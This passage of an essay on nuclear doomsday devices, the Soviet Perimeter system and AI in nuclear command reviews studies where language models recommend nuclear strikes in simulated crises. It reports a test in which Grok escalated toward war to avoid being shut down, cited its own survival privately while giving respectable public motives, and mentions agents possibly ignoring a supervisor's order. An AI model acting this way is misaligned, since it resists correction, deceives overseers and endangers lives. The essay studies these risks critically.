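Another suggestion is a compulsory delay. Each party announces its commitment, waits to see what the others do, and then decides whether to make it binding. Under that rule the Soviets would have announced their machine before arming it. But the delay might start new races, and it works only if everyone accepts the rule. The whole argument also assumes that agents can convince one another that they are bound, which Schelling doubted governments could do.

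### A fixed rule and a learned system

The computers in the film follow a fixed rule exactly, but their designers chose the wrong rule. A modern AI system learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers can't list in advance every circumstance in which it would act. It also has to interpret the situation, which could be an advantage. It might notice, as Petrov did, that launching only five missiles would be a strange way to start a war. But it can also go wrong for reasons no programmer would have put into a rule.

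*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine language models as advisers to a fictional country, Alpha, in a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. After nine scripted rounds of escalation, each model chose Alpha's last move on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that won the game at no risk. In a version where Alpha was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one.

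Touchent then told the models which language to reason in. With the same English prompt, Claude launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese it often brought up moral costs the prompt had not mentioned. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent had told the models that their leaders expected to win and had presented the decision as a game, so these figures are poor estimates of what the models would advise in a real crisis. But the strategic situation was the same in English and Japanese, and no sensible designer would want a launch decision to depend on the language of reasoning.

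A learned system might also resist correction, as the film's machine does, even if nobody designed it to. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) tested something closer to this. Five models each played an AI managing a minor naval incident, and all of them chose a diplomatic protest every time. When Fitoussi added that parliament would permanently shut the AI down that night if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, despite a 10% risk of war. It kept doing so when Fitoussi raised the risk to 60%. Grok mentioned its own survival in its private reasoning in 93% of cases, but gave more respectable motives publicly. The other four models almost always accepted shutdown.

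This informal test was published on a personal blog, and its scenario put the model's survival in direct conflict with peace. It is still a clear example of a model risking war to avoid replacement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related worry from earlier simulations, that an agent might ignore a supervisor's direct order if it reasoned that a nuclear strike was worth the harm.

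### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

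The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 seemed almost passive in open-ended games but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Payne attributes one case to a deliberate choice by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step and the accident rule raised it to all-out war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these as choices. If the main account is right, GPT-5.2 went close to the edge in those two cases, meant to stop there, and fell by accident, much as Schelling's climber might.

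Payne's games are also relevant to Strangelove's claim that a credible threat keeps the peace. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible and were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but credibility clearly didn't determine the outcome by itself.

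Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They also think the models' aggression is unsurprising, because the published writing on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Kahn's, is mostly about threats and resolve and contains much less about how to back down or accept defeat. If they are right, models may have learned to escalate partly from the literature that explains why a Doomsday Machine would be credible.

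In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect the rules of the game instead. Their models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is correct; both could be. Either way, whoever writes the objective for such a system may be making a more dangerous decision than they realise. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or further bargaining.

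The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying details such as which country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models chose threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. On average, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

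These results conflict less with Payne's than they first appear to, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. If two players each had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, nearly half of such games would involve nuclear use. That is still far short of 95%, so the pressure of a continuing contest probably matters too. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their format left out options such as asking for more information or negotiating in private.

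They also asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) argues that war games run with language models should not inform policy without an auditable safety case.

Inconsistency on this scale would also make a language model a poor Doomsday Machine by Strangelove's standard. An enemy could not be sure that the model would retaliate, and the model's owners could not be sure that it would not launch without an attack. The owners would be making something like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, without knowing how large the chance was. Engineers could force a model to give the same answer whenever it received the same prompt, but the prompt in a real crisis is unlikely to exactly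 match any prompt they had tested.

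## The argument that states do not hand the decision to machines

Herman Kahn expected both superpowers to reject a Doomsday Machine because they had too much to lose. In *Untied Hands* (2025), the political scientist Dan Reiter argues more broadly that governments avoid nearly all the methods Schelling described for tying their hands, and that none has given a computer the power to start a war. If he is right, Strangelove's reasoning, even if sound, is a poor guide to what states will do.

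### Avoiding the wrong war

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the book's first chapter, Reiter (2025) accepts that a government makes a more believable threat when it can't back down. But it also loses the ability to stay out of what he calls the wrong war, one that its leaders would rather avoid when the time comes. Kissov gets such a war in the film. Reiter thinks this mistake would be so harmful, especially with nuclear weapons, that leaders prefer to keep their options open, even if that leaves some doubt about their threats.

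They can reduce that doubt in other ways, such as "sinking costs", which means paying for something expensive before anyone challenges the commitment. A costly new missile force, for example, shows that a government is serious but doesn't oblige it to fight. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands when they can, even though this makes war more likely. Reiter counters that leaders hardly ever tie their hands in practice.

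He concentrates on the years since 1945 and looks at five methods: brinkmanship, alliance treaties and public promises, small "tripwire" forces whose deaths would draw their country into a war, leaders who are mad or pretend to be, and automatic retaliation. He finds that every alliance treaty of the period is worded loosely enough for a member to stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all feigned madness, and it failed each time. Reiter reports some exceptions, such as President Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam.

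Reiter's most contentious claim about brinkmanship is that states never deliberately create a risk of accidental war, and that fear of such a war has almost never made an opponent give way. If he is right, Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is about as rare in practice as the Doomsday Machine. Reiter also considers the Cuban missile crisis much less dangerous than most people believe, which is hard to reconcile with Dixit, McAdams and Skeath's model of it as a game of chicken.

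In a later chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), Reiter concludes that no state has enabled a computer to carry out a commitment to go to war independently of people. The clearest evidence against his theory would be a government that did this to make its threats believable. But he allows that states sometimes limit their own freedom to choose in narrow circumstances, though as little as they can. That makes his theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because he could treat a single automated arsenal as one of the exceptions.

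The historical record is also short. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons have had them for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each country had a 0.6% chance every year of automating its arsenal, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no case in those 500 years (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Yet at the same rate, the chance that at least one of the nine would do it in the next 30 years is about 80%. The true rate is probably far lower, but the absence of cases can't prove that.

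Reiter's evidence about motives therefore matters more than his count. Much of it comes from American, Soviet and Chinese documents on the Cold War, so it is a less certain guide to the motives of a government that has a small arsenal and fears losing everything in one attack.

### How Perimeter worked

The hardest case for Reiter is Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand, which went into service in 1985. Nicholas Thompson described how it worked in Wired in 2009, after interviewing people who knew it from the inside, including Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped to build it. In Thompson's account it had four steps:

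1. The system normally lay dormant. In a crisis, a senior official could switch it on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they found one, the system tested its communication links to the General Staff. If the links still worked, and no further sign of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down, because someone was presumably still alive to give orders.
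4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

If those officers decided to retaliate, they would fire command missiles. These would fly over the country and radio launch orders to whatever nuclear missiles had survived.

| | The film's Doomsday Machine | Perimeter, in Thompson's account |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, or an attempt to disarm the machine | A nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the General Staff, after an official has switched the system on |
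| Human role | None once the machine is running | An official activates it and officers in a bunker launch |
| Scale | All human and animal life | Retaliation with the surviving Soviet missiles |
| Reversibility | None | Officials can leave it off, and the officers can refuse to fire, but nobody can recall the missiles |
| Secrecy | Secret, with an announcement planned for the following Monday | Secret until after the Cold War |

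Perimeter and the Doomsday Machine have similar triggers, and neither reacts to a radar warning alone. In other respects Perimeter is closer to the film's Plan R, because it gives subordinates authority to retaliate once their leaders are dead. It is also better protected against someone like General Ripper. Ripper only had to pretend that an attack had happened, whereas a rogue officer in the bunker could have used Perimeter only if it was already on, a nuclear weapon had really exploded and the line to Moscow was dead.

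### A system for waiting

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have made their threats more believable to Americans. Thompson, quoted by Klein (2009) in *The Soviets Really Did Have a Doomsday Machine*, gives two reasons for the secrecy. The Soviets feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system, but the main reason, according to Yarynich and another insider, Alexander Zheleznyakov, was that they had built it "to deter themselves".

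Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader who hears that American missiles may be minutes away could be tempted to launch at once, because waiting for confirmation could mean dying before giving any order. The leader can instead switch Perimeter on and wait, since the officers in the bunker can still retaliate if the attack is real. If the alarm is false, nothing explodes and nobody fires. Zheleznyakov said that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

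Schelling had made much the same argument for weapons that can survive a first strike, and with Perimeter it also applies to the people who give the order. This explanation also fits Reiter's theory. Living leaders gained time to avoid the wrong war, and they gave up a choice they could no longer make once they were dead. It should have been easiest to let a computer take over at that point, but in this account the designers still left the final decision to officers.

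The explanation comes from Soviet insiders and is flattering. A leader who felt sure of revenge might also have taken more risks in a crisis.

### What remains disputed

Accounts differ on whether the Soviet system left the final launch decision to people. In interviews with American researchers in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a system that leaders would activate only in a crisis. Once activated, it would launch automatically in response to a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure. Viktor Surikov, a weapons specialist, told the same researchers that he had worked on an automatic design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it. In his history of the arms race, *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman likewise concludes that the Soviets considered a fully automatic system but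 chose one with officers in a bunker.

Reiter sides with this second version and says that Perimeter did not enable computers to start a nuclear war. If Korobushin was right, Reiter is wrong about Perimeter and wrong that no state has ever automated the decision. His explanation of why states avoid tying their hands would be weakened less, because a secret system could not have been meant to influence an enemy.

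Perimeter's current condition is even less clear. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it existed and was on duty. Russia has not published a technical description, so outsiders can't tell how much of the original design remains or whether officers still make the final decision.

Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, brought up the system during an online quarrel with Donald Trump over Trump's deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine. Trump told Medvedev to watch his words and warned that he was entering "very dangerous territory". On 31 July 2025 Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while joking that no such thing existed. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions", but did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons.

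Like Khrushchev's talk of rockets that would "fly automatically", Medvedev's remark evoked an automatic threat without committing Russia to anything. He didn't say that anyone had switched Perimeter on, or that Russia's leaders couldn't stop it. The remark didn't make Trump back down in public, though one exchange on social media is hardly a test of deterrence.

### Who has promised human control

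Four of the nine nuclear powers have publicly promised to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. China and the United States made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of late 2026, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made a comparable pledge. Chatham House has proposed extending the agreement between Xi and Biden to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate statements if a joint one proves too difficult.

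The agreement between Xi and Biden covers only the decision, so a country could comply while relying on AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and suggest a response. The three Western governments also promised human involvement in "informing" the decision, though they didn't say how much. Perimeter, as Thompson describes it, would probably satisfy the Xi-Biden agreement, since officers decide whether to fire.

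None of these pledges comes with inspections, and a government could drop its pledge in a crisis. A better reason to expect human control to last, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), is that political leaders don't want to give up the most important decision of their lives. On this view, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered the alternative. A 2025 American defence law also calls for a human in the loop, and China's command structure gives launch authority to one man, the chairman of its Central Military Commission.

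AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 public requests by the Chinese military for AI-related proposals. None was for a project that used AI to make nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about ordinary procurement, but a military that wanted such a system would be unlikely to advertise for it.

The article goes too far when it argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to delegate. The authoritarian Soviet leadership prepared to let duty officers start a nuclear retaliation. Its willingness to delegate seems to have depended on whether the leaders expected to be alive to give the order.

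AI could make that fear more common. Chinese military researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike their country's missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies described in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). A government with that worry could hide its missiles better or build more of them, but it would also have a stronger reason to delegate authority in advance or automate retaliation. Reiter's theory is least reassuring here because it depends on leaders valuing the freedom to wait, and a government that expects to lose its forces in the first minutes gains little from waiting.

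### When a person only approves

A government can keep a human in the loop and still leave that person with little to decide. In Slovic and Lin's view, today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war "even if people nominally remain in charge". It could do so by shaping what leaders know, without launching anything or even recommending a strike.

This concern is practical because the United States is modernising its nuclear command and control. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that US early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI could improve how those systems process and verify launch data and present it to officials.

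An example with invented numbers shows what a person can contribute. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In ordinary times, a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. Over 100,000 days there will be about ten false alarms and one real one, so each alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. An official who hears that the system is wrong on just 0.01% of days could easily assume that an alarm means an attack is almost certain.

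If relations were instead so bad that the chance of an attack today was 1%, the same alarm would be about 99% likely to be real. The official therefore contributes most by judging separately how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Petrov's check worked because it did not depend on the warning system. If AI also supplies the intelligence behind the official's judgement, one mistake could distort both the alarm and the check on it.

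Having little time makes this harder. AI Frontiers observes that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban missile crisis, advisers suggested many of the most dangerous options in the first few days, but the government had time to reject them. Hypersonic weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences would leave even less time.

Slovic and Lin worry more about how people think than about officials who approve everything a computer suggests. One of their concerns is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of people suffering. They draw on *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a war with Iran that the United States could win on the ground. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops.

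When people saw only one nuclear option, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% supported one that would kill two million. When they later saw both together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using nuclear weapons at all rose to 40%, apparently because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

The study surveyed members of the public, not a president in a crisis, and it didn't involve AI. But it does show that people with accurate casualty figures can still choose differently depending on which options they see. An AI system that drafted the list of options could therefore influence the outcome, even if a person made the choice freely and all the facts were right. The pledges of human control don't address this directly, although the Western promise about "informing" decisions comes closest.

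### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The format apparently made the claim look like it came from ordinary analysis.

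Military aircraft were in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That goes far beyond the reported facts. American forces were planning to board a ship, and a nuclear war would have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) gives the same basic account, but both articles rely on a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. The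 military gave CNN no comment. The main events are plausible, but nobody has independently confirmed them.

People made all the decisions in this account. A chatbot misled an analyst, whose report misled the people who planned the operation and then stopped it. Because they had kept the freedom to change their minds, they avoided what Reiter would call the wrong war. But AI Frontiers' assurance that leaders won't blindly follow a machine's advice would have been little help, because the officials apparently didn't realise at first that AI had helped to produce the report. They had time to find out, but in a missile attack they might have had less than ten minutes.
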